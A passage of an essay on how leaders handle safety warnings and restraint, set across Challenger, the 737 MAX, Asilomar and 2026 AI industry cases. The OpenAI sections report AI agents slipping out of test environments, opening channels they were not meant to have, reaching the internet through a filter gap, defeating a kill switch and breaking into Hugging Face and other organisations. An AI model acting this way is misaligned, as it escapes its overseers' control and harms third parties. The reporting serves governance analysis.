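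Vaughan's account starts in 1981, when engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight, which the design did not allow for. They investigated, decided that they understood the cause, showed by tests and calculation that a ring could lose more material and still work, and recorded the risk as acceptable. The next flight went well. When later flights brought worse damage, the same group repeated these steps and widened the range of damage it would accept. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Both managers and engineers took part, including some engineers who argued against the Challenger launch in 1986.

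Vaughan argued that much of what outsiders saw as rule-breaking was normal practice at NASA. In 1985 NASA formally restricted launches because of the seals, and Mulloy waived the restriction for every flight that followed. The commission treated the waivers as a failure of safety, but Vaughan found that NASA's own rules prescribed a waiver for a risk that engineers had analysed and accepted. She also argued that managers routinely made the decision when engineering evidence was unclear, so Mason's remark about hats would not have seemed scandalous to the people in the room.

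Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, had already identified the error in the reasoning. Officials spoke of a safety factor of three because the gas had eaten only a third of the way through the ring. Feynman compared this to a bridge designed to carry a load without any damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through when a lorry crosses, the crack means that the engineers have misunderstood the bridge, not that it has a safety factor of three.

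Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than it explains the last night. By then Boisjoly had put in writing that he no longer accepted the damage as normal, and Thiokol's vice-president had recommended against launching. Long habit can explain why Mulloy demanded better numbers than the engineers had. It does less to excuse the managers for treating the lack of proof as a reason to launch, at a temperature more than 20 degrees Fahrenheit below any they had tried. People who had gone along with everyone else since 1981 resemble Bell in the earlier example, who never asked, but the managers who decided that night had been warned.

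NASA repeated the pattern with the shuttle *Columbia*. Insulating foam had struck shuttles on many flights, and managers had come to see the damage as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam made a hole in *Columbia*'s wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers refused, and seven more astronauts died during re-entry.

### The 737 MAX

Damage can come to seem normal only after a run of flights that end safely, and Boeing's 737 MAX had no such history. The airliner entered service in May 2017, and within two years new software had contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

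The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. In 2016 it extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail's control surface about four times as far as before. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor failed, the software could force the nose down repeatedly.

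The US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing employees had seen parts of the problem years earlier. In 2012, a test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2015, an engineer emailed colleagues to ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

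None of these people demanded that Boeing stop the project, and their concerns did not spread far within the company. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved the 2016 change to the software, but he told the committee's staff that he learned only after the first crash that MCAS depended on one sensor. As with the five contributors to the AI release, people at Boeing knew facts that no single decision-maker had put together.

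Boeing played down the MCAS software to avoid simulator training for pilots. It had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could move to the MAX without time in a simulator, and had agreed to cut the price of each Southwest Airlines plane by $1 million if regulators required simulator sessions. Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and FAA officials agreed without knowing how powerful it had become. The Boeing pilot who made the request tried the software in a simulator that November and wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

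In 2017 Boeing discovered that a cockpit alert meant to show pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the planes. It decided that the fault did not affect safety and scheduled the repair for 2020. It did not tell the airlines or the FAA until after the first crash.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia with 189 people on board. Within days investigators suspected a faulty sensor, and Boeing's leaders could no longer say they had not been warned. They chose to keep the planes flying while their engineers rewrote the flight-control software, MCAS. Boeing reminded airlines of an existing procedure for a tail surface that moves on its own, but did not mention MCAS until it explained the system a few days later. At a meeting in November, American Airlines pilots complained to Boeing executives that they had not known about MCAS. In December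 the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software was not changed, but it let the flights continue while Boeing worked on the repair.

The executives reasoned that trained pilots could deal with the fault now that they knew about it. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew began by following Boeing's procedure but lost control, and all 157 people on board died. Two days later Boeing declared full confidence in the plane. It did not recommend grounding it until 13 March, the day the FAA ordered a grounding and after most other countries had grounded it. The planes stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

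Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, told senators in October 2019 that the company would have decided differently after the Lion Air crash if it had known then what it learned later. The board dismissed him in December, and shareholders later sued the directors over their oversight. His defence is partly convincing for the years before the crash, when the evidence was scattered among people well below him, but much weaker for the four months after it. He did not know the exact cause of the crash, but he knew that the software could overpower a crew that did not understand it, and every flight in those months exposed passengers to a risk they had not heard about.

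### OpenAI's release dates

Months before OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026, two employees wrote to senior executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, either to gauge how advanced they were or to keep them secure. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead "as quickly as possible" so that the models could come out on time. The employees say the company added no safeguards as a result. The New York Times, which saw the emails, published the story on 29 September, and Business Standard reprinted it as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

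The newspaper did not name the executives who replied. According to a fuller Chinese account, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the everyday security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them. He added that the company recognised it needed to move faster on safety and had slowed some of its development.

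OpenAI saw the first signs of trouble about eight weeks before it understood that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and other organisations. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through a channel it was not supposed to have, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July the company opened a security incident after the agents disrupted one of its internal services. The leaders who handled it did not know what the other team had seen in May, so they repaired the service and the tests resumed. Investigators worked out what the agents had been doing and connected it with the Hugging Face break-in only on 19 and 20 July.

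OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), largely supports the point the two employees had raised. The company already used software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous behaviour, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI calculated that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate partly reflects hindsight, because the researchers had improved the software using what they learned from the incident.

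There was a legitimate reason to relax some of the safeguards. A test of how well a model can attack computers will underestimate its ability if other software blocks the attacks. But a monitor that only watches would not have affected the result, so this reason does not explain why nobody was watching. In their reported answer, the executives did not mention it. They cited the timetable, which was a reason to want to continue but had no bearing on whether the monitoring was good enough.

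Other employees had complained about security for much longer. Five people told Reuters that staff had taken concerns to top leaders and the board, some before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some staff came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). They feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could steal OpenAI's technology fairly easily, partly because anyone with access to its main store of code could see details of many unrelated projects. In October OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room, and federal prosecutors charged one of its engineers with planting it. Will DePue, a researcher who had left in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

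OpenAI answered that it is among the most targeted organisations in the world, that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed its security programme was working. It also said it keeps its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls. Two people told Reuters that the company had begun to change course, and one of them said an executive had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August.

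In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had used an Anthropic model to help find a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey at first disparaged the lengths the researchers had gone to, 凤凰网 reports. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500 for the discovery.

These complaints deserve different weights. The emails concerned monitoring during tests, and missing monitoring then contributed to the accident, so they most closely resemble the shuttle engineers' warning. But the employees do not seem to have predicted an escape or set a limit as definite as 53°F. The older complaints were mostly about theft by people. Leaders had heard for years that security was taking second place, but they could not have learned from these complaints that agents were about to break out. Nearly all the sources are anonymous, and reporters went looking for them after something had gone wrong.

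Similar incidents at other companies also complicate the case against OpenAI's executives. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. It reported three incidents in July, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three to an outside firm's test environment, which a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Anthropic had METR investigate, with access to its staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions in one of the institute's tests. Google and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models.

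Four companies had accidents of this type within months, so OpenAI might have had one even if its executives had sent a better reply. That weakens the claim that their reply caused the break-in, but it does not justify the reply. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who had earlier described a chilling effect on safety research, blamed OpenAI's careless training and poor safeguards in particular, but added that its rivals were not much better.

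### Hindsight and false alarms

People who read about these warnings today know what happened next, and that knowledge distorts their judgement. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this effect in 1975 with a passage about a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Readers who did not know the result put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average. Readers he had told of the British victory put it at 57%, although he had asked them to judge from the same passage. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was.

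Hindsight also affects judgements of blame. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those deciding beforehand, 24% thought the city should pay. Of those told that the city had not paid and a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent.

The choice of cases makes the problem worse. People study the Thiokol teleconference because a shuttle exploded. They rarely study the objections that engineers raised before flights that landed safely, though a large project may have hundreds of objections and a leader who stopped for every one would never launch anything.

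How far a poor record of past warnings excuses leaders who override a new one depends on the cost of checking it. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff object to 50 releases and are right about one. If each objection delays a release by two weeks, at a cost of $100 million, heeding all 50 costs $5 billion. That is worth spending to prevent a $100 billion disaster, but not a $1 billion one. Now suppose that two days of extra testing can show whether a warning is right. The company then has 50 two-day delays and one two-week delay, which together cost about $800 million, so checking is worthwhile even to prevent the smaller disaster. A poor record may therefore justify checking a new warning quickly, but it rarely justifies skipping the check.

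Judging leaders by results can also be too lenient. Managers launched a shuttle at 53°F in January 1985, the O-rings barely held, and no commission asked who had approved the launch. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI's agents injured nobody. If the executives' reply was poor, it would have been equally poor whether the agents had stayed inside the test or shut down a hospital.

### What a leader must do before going ahead

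Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a review after a disaster should judge the decision rather than its outcome. Reviewers would ask whether the people in charge disclosed the evidence, stated how uncertain they were, answered the warning in writing and did not retaliate against the critic. A leader who did these things has a defence even if the project ends badly, but one who ignored a warning without recording a reason does not. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that judging surgeons by outcomes leads some to keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients.

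This suggests that before overriding a warning, a leader must hear it, answer it with reasons, and set a condition for stopping.

Leaders have heard a warning only if they get it in the words of those who gave it, or at least know that those people still object. NASA's top officials turned no one away, but they still failed to hear the warning because managers below them had decided the matter was closed. They would be blameless only if they had good grounds to expect such a dispute to reach them. Teal is in a similar position over the single sensor. A chief executive cannot read every email, so her duty is mostly to set up a way for serious objections to reach her even when the managers in between think they have dealt with them.

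A leader's answer to a warning has to address the danger that the warning describes. OpenAI's executives reportedly answered a question about monitoring with a release date. Thiokol's managers sent a fax that discussed the cold and gave technical reasons, but their case shows that a written answer is not sufficient. They conceded most of what the engineers had said about cold rubber, then relied on a margin that nobody had tested at that temperature. Leaders can check their answer by showing it to the person who raised the alarm before going ahead, and recording whether that person still objects. Boisjoly would still have objected. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the challenge must come before the decision, because an objection filed afterwards cannot change it.

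Stopping conditions are the easiest of the three to neglect, because a leader who has just decided to proceed does not want to plan for being wrong. Thiokol's engineers had supplied one, a minimum temperature, and the managers deleted it without substituting a lower one. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing could have told airlines what further finding would lead it to ask for a grounding. OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this sort. It says that when its monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, the staff on duty should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. For alerts of that severity, the rule reverses the default that applied on 27 June, when the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the test.

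In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The project's leaders took the idea seriously, even though nobody would have been left to blame them if they were wrong. Hans Bethe calculated that it would not happen, and others checked the physics again before the first test. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders, reportedly said years later that they would have stopped if the calculated chance had been above about three in a million, although Bethe disputed the story.

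A leader can complete all three steps and still make a reckless decision, for instance by setting a condition too extreme to be met in time. Outsiders therefore have to judge whether the leader's reasons were good, as well as whether there were any. To do that, they need a record written before anyone knew the result. Executives may be reluctant to keep one, because a written answer to a warning is evidence that they received it.

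## Decisions to hold back

Some leaders have stopped work on much weaker evidence than Thiokol's managers had. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg put off part of an experiment after a younger colleague telephoned him to object, and three years later he helped persuade his whole field to pause. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also gave things up for safety or principle, though usually under more pressure than Berg faced.

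### Paul Berg and the tumour virus

Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a 31-year-old microbiologist there, rang Berg to object that the bacteria might carry tumour genes into people. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Pollack later called research of this kind a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

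Berg asked other scientists for their views, and that autumn he told his co-workers to postpone the step with *E. coli*. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe. Nobody had ordered him to stop, and he lost little by stopping. He still made the hybrid molecule, published the method in 1972 and shared the Nobel Prize in chemistry in 1980.

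The danger was also uncertain. Some early polio vaccine had contained SV40, and experts at a conference Berg organised in January 1973 found no sign of extra cancer among the several million people who had received it.

### A whole field pauses

By 1973 researchers had an enzyme that let them splice DNA from almost any two sources. Berg and six other scientists met in April 1974 to discuss the risks. One of them, Norton Zinder, reportedly said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. In July their group published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of work. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria or to other viral DNA. Berg (2004) writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*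 that many scientists protested but everyone complied.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions for each experiment matched its risk. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, championed one such precaution, using weakened organisms that could not survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning only four or five people voted against the organisers' statement. They included James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Stanley Cohen, who complained that he had not seen the wording.

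The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the statement as interim rules the next day and issued full guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical protection, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers. For some experiments they also required bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

Several things made the pause possible. It covered only a few experiments, and a conference would soon review it. The researchers knew one another, and the NIH paid for most of their work and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. Few of them yet had a company or a product to protect.

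The scientists at Asilomar did face some pressure. On the last evening, a law professor told them how courts might hold them liable for accidents and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up writing their rules. Fredrickson writes that this made them more determined to reach an agreement. Berg later acknowledged that they did not want to leave the rules to others.

The seven-month moratorium was the smallest part of the burden on researchers. The rules stayed strict until the end of 1978, and laboratories had to pay for secure facilities. By 1977 the public controversy left Berg hardly any time for research, and he told a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", according to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute. Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response".

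The pause probably did not prevent a disaster. Scientists have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments, and Berg knew of no documented harm to public health from them. Fredrickson argues that this should not count when we judge the people at Asilomar, who could not have known it. Watson had given a good reason for caution in 1973. When a colleague suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable for the sake of progress against cancer, Watson objected that those who died could easily have no connection to the research.

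### Who took part at Asilomar

Those people had no say at Asilomar. On the third day, participants received a letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The group insisted that such decisions "must not be made without public participation" and asked participants to continue the moratorium until the public had a way to take part. The conference did not formally discuss the letter.

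Berg had chosen the scientists who came, and nearly all of them did the research or planned to. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the conference ended. The organisers kept tapes of the sessions but proposed that nobody copy or distribute them, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues wrote in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. The organisers also left out most questions about the uses of genetic engineering. Berg and Singer (1995) defended that choice in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, arguing that time was short and that uses such as altering human genes were still remote.

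The narrow agenda may also have allowed them to agree. When one of the few non-scientists present reunited many of the leading participants 25 years later, they concluded that the conference had worked only because the organisers had confined it to safety, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015).

Cambridge, Massachusetts, and other cities held tense public debates about the research, and New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill. Zinder, who had wished for the courage to stop the experiments, was among the biologists who successfully lobbied the governor to veto it. Senator Edward Kennedy's plan for a federal commission failed in the House of Representatives, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015).

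Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that self-regulation of this kind protected scientists' independence for a while but eventually led to distrust. Berg, by contrast, thought scientists won the public's trust by raising the alarm about their own work. Both could be right about different people. Berg's account explains why Congress left the field alone, but someone living near a laboratory could admire the scientists' honesty and still want a say in what they did there. The scientists were the best judges of whether weakened bacteria would survive in a sewer, but that gave them no special authority to decide how much risk their neighbours should bear.

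### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's best-known refusal concerned uses of its models. In July 2025 the company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. It relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the Pentagon from using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court opinion's account of what happened next. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave him three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, meaning that relying on it could endanger the department's systems. Three days later the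 department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors also may not use Claude for Pentagon work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation against the company for its speech and that the Pentagon had denied it a fair process. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) thought it would probably agree to a rehearing, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* In the meantime the Pentagon may continue to exclude Claude.

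Anthropic could have accepted Hegseth's term, but refused knowing that it would probably lose the contract. The $200 million was about a quarter of 1% of what it raised from investors in November, so it could afford the loss, and its founders did not have to fear that outside shareholders would dismiss them. But the designation may also put off companies that do business with the Pentagon, and Anthropic has made an enemy of a government whose help it wants in slowing the industry down.

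The refusal probably didn't make anyone safer. By September the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. If its other suppliers accept any lawful use, the Pentagon can still do what Anthropic refused to help with. The refusal might have a larger effect if it encourages other companies to keep similar limits, but the punishment that followed could just as easily discourage them.

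### Whether an executive may refuse the government

Amodei's critics object that voters elect governments to decide how a country defends itself, and nobody elected him. On this view, Congress and the courts should decide what the military may do with AI, and suppliers should not add their own prohibitions. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, Eastman (2026) stresses that the Pentagon need not depend on a company whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

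The reply is that Anthropic declined to supply one product for two purposes. This did not decide what the military may do, because the Pentagon could still buy elsewhere or build its own. Anthropic was more like the engineer who asks to move off a weapons contract than a chief executive who imposes a risk on strangers. Even Milton Friedman allowed people to refuse work they objected to, though he would have asked whether the owners agreed. "Lawful" is also a weak limit when legislators have not yet considered what a new technology can do.

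This reply is persuasive when the refusal is stated openly in a contract, but less so when the supplier can change the product after the army has come to rely on it. Unlike a rifle maker, who cannot alter rifles already in soldiers' hands, an AI company can train its model to refuse certain orders. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, said the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work that the department considered authorised. That concern justifies choosing another supplier or demanding the right to inspect the model.

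Judge Lin accepted that the military has wide latitude in choosing its suppliers but found that the designation went further and punished a critic, as CDR Salamander (2026) notes in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*. In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic argued that the Washington ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over every contractor, even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). If refusing a contract can lead to official punishment, executives' freedom to act on conscience will depend on how much their companies can afford to lose.

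*AI Companies Need Responsible Leaders, Not Ethical Ones* (2026) makes a different criticism, arguing that companies should take responsibility for outcomes and manage their consequences instead of reducing everything to a black-or-white moral question. This is close to Weber's ethic of responsibility, and it has some force, because a supplier that walks away loses any influence over how the military uses AI. But Anthropic had accepted most military work, with two exceptions, so it had not treated the question as black and white. Its position resembles that of Weber's mature politician, who weighs consequences until he reaches a point where he will not go on.

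### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It announced the two-week pause on 18 August 2026, a month after it learned of the break-in, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*.

The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent was practising web searches during training. It was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a machine can look up, and used it to reach a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch had also failed. The company stopped that training run, then suspended all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had checked the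 repair and tried to break the system again. It restarted on 1 October.

OpenAI explained unusually clearly why it paused. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe enough, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. When the agent proved the first assumption false, the safety case no longer held. No law required OpenAI to stop, but it could hardly have continued without contradicting that safety case. Writing down the conditions that safety depends on makes it harder for a leader to carry on when one of them fails.

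The pause lasted eleven days and did not stop OpenAI from selling products. On 29 September, while it was still in force, the company presented a range of new products at its developer conference, including a personal assistant. On 23 October, the company said that it would no longer let frontier models use the live internet during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. This restriction may hold the company back more than the pause did, because it continues to affect every new model.

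The September pause probably made people a little safer, because OpenAI found a specific hole and closed it. The August pause is less encouraging, since another agent got out within weeks of its end. The August work may have repaired other faults, but two weeks were apparently not enough to find all the serious ones.

Altman also said on 29 September that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reported. There is a good argument for waiting, because a company that has just promised investors rapid growth will find it harder to stop training. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so it was not giving up the money it needed to compete. The recent break-ins might also have made a share sale difficult, whatever its leaders wanted. Altman named no test for when the company would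 be ready, so outsiders cannot tell whether he has kept his word.

### Withholding a discovery

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping anyone develop cryptographic attacks.

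The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They urged everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses new methods based on different mathematics and designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave up credit for a major discovery, at least for now, but continued the research. They opposed calls to restrict American companies' work on cryptography, arguing that other laboratories would make the same discoveries. Anthropic had also published separate work on theoretical weaknesses in two of the post-quantum methods. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, these weaknesses are not serious enough for anyone to abandon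 the methods. It is reasonable to withhold attacks on systems in use while publishing more theoretical results, provided that the company judges correctly which results are which.

Secrecy has drawbacks for other people. Johnson describes a week of increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks would be exposed within days. On 2 December the National Security Agency had called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but in a joint statement with two other agencies it found no immediate and widespread threat. Bitcoin owners still do not know whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics behind their transactions. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) complains that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and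 the officials they consult.

Science for the People made a similar complaint about Asilomar, but the complaint is weaker against the companies. Berg and his colleagues could describe the experiments they feared without giving much help to anyone who wanted to do harm, whereas publishing an attack on a widely used cipher gives readers the means to carry it out. The companies could still let independent cryptographers check their claims in confidence.

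Withholding the details protects organisations only until someone else discovers them. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third may well do so too. The secrecy gives organisations time to switch to the new methods, but that time will be wasted if they treat the words "no immediate threat" as permission to wait.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares the decisions by what prompted them, how long they lasted and what competitors could gain from them.

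| Decision | What prompted it | Length | What rivals could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on gene splicing | A possible danger, before any accident | About seven months | Little, because everyone stopped |
| Anthropic's refusal | Two uses it objected to | Still in force | The Pentagon's business |
| OpenAI's September pause | An agent's escape | Eleven days | A little time |
| OpenAI's delayed share sale | Doubts about its safety decisions after the break-ins | No fixed end | An earlier chance to raise money from the public |
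| Withheld cryptography | Weaknesses in systems now in use | No fixed end | Little, unless they find the weaknesses too |

Leaders seem most willing to hold back when the sacrifice is limited. Berg's colleagues deferred two types of experiment, OpenAI stopped for less than two weeks, and Anthropic gave up one customer. Neither company gave up its main product or its competitive position. It also helps if the danger is concrete enough to describe to a doubtful colleague, such as tumour genes in a gut bacterium or an agent that has reached the internet.

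Restraint is also easier when an organisation has few rivals or when its rivals stop too. The gene-splicing pause held worldwide partly because nobody who respected it lost much to a competitor. The two AI companies withheld their cryptography findings jointly. Anthropic's refusal is the exception, because competitors could take its place immediately. Its money and secure founders made refusing easier, but most companies lack these advantages.

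A long slowdown in frontier AI of the kind Amodei has proposed fits these conditions poorly, because it would be expensive for companies with eager rivals and investors. Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work even for the biology disputes of 2004, because so many of them involved economic interests and deep moral disagreement. He also thought it had mattered that the scientists agreed before a settled opposition formed, but it is too late for AI companies to do the same.

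### Why restraint leaves little evidence

When a pause prevents an accident, nobody sees the accident that would have happened. Suppose scientists think there is a 10% chance that an experiment is dangerous, and they stop it completely. After a year without harm, they should still put the chance at 10%, because a stopped experiment would cause no harm whether or not it was dangerous. If they had continued, and a dangerous experiment would cause visible harm in half of all years, a year without harm would have lowered their estimate to about 5%. Scientists can learn more about the danger by continuing, but doing so may cause a disaster.

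This makes cautious leaders easy to mock. Watson could call the moratorium silly because researchers had gone back to work and nothing had happened. The NIH's guidelines on gene splicing partly solved this problem by letting scientists resume work under strict precautions and relax them as evidence accumulated. Berg and Singer recommended the same approach for other uncertain hazards. It works best when early mistakes are small and containable, which is less certain for an AI system that can copy itself or reach the internet.

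The known cases are also unrepresentative. Leaders usually announce restraint that does them credit or that they cannot hide, such as a pause after an escape. A chief executive who cancels a dangerous training run may tell nobody, partly because competitors would learn from the announcement what is possible. We therefore cannot count how often leaders hold back, or compare it fairly with how often they go ahead. Companies could make their pauses easier to judge by recording beforehand what they fear, what they will check during the pause, and what result would show that the pause was unnecessary.

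## Who can hold a chief executive to account

Even when a company writes down the conditions for ending a pause, someone still needs the right to read the record and object to it. Journalists, senators, directors and, since October 2026, researchers with desks in the companies' offices question the leaders of AI companies, but few of these questioners can do anything about a bad answer.

### Explaining oneself to someone who can act

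In 2007 Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, set out an influential definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a chief executive, and a forum, such as a board, a court or a parliament. The actor has to tell the forum what she did and justify it. The forum can question her and judge her conduct, and she may then face consequences. If Dunn, the executive who approved a model with five tests missing, answered to her board in this way, she would have to tell the directors about the missing tests. They could ask why she had not waited, decide whether her reasons were good enough, and then block the next release or dismiss her.

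The consequences only have to be possible, and someone other than the forum can impose them. An audit office usually cannot punish a wasteful agency, but it can report the waste to parliament, which can then put pressure on the minister.

Companies often offer transparency and consultation, but neither meets the definition of accountability. A test report on a website gives a forum information it can use, but nobody in particular has the job of reading it and demanding an explanation. Consultation lets people influence a decision beforehand but gives them no power to judge it afterwards.

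For Bovens, having to explain oneself in front of television cameras can be a sufficient consequence, because bad publicity can end a career. By that standard, Amodei's interview on *60 Minutes* was closer to accountability than to answerability alone. But Bovens also requires the actor to be under some obligation to appear, and Amodei could have declined. A founder who controls most of the votes can also keep the job despite a lot of bad publicity.

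### Four days in November 2023

A board's strongest power is to remove the chief executive, and OpenAI's board used it in 2023. A nonprofit controlled the company at the time, and its directors owed their duty to its mission, not to investors. Four of the six directors voted to remove Sam Altman: Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They announced the decision on 17 November, saying only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

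Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board and heard the news shortly before the public did. Over the weekend investors and executives pressed the directors to take Altman back. On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Many of them had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

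Sutskever signed the letter himself. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new members joined him.

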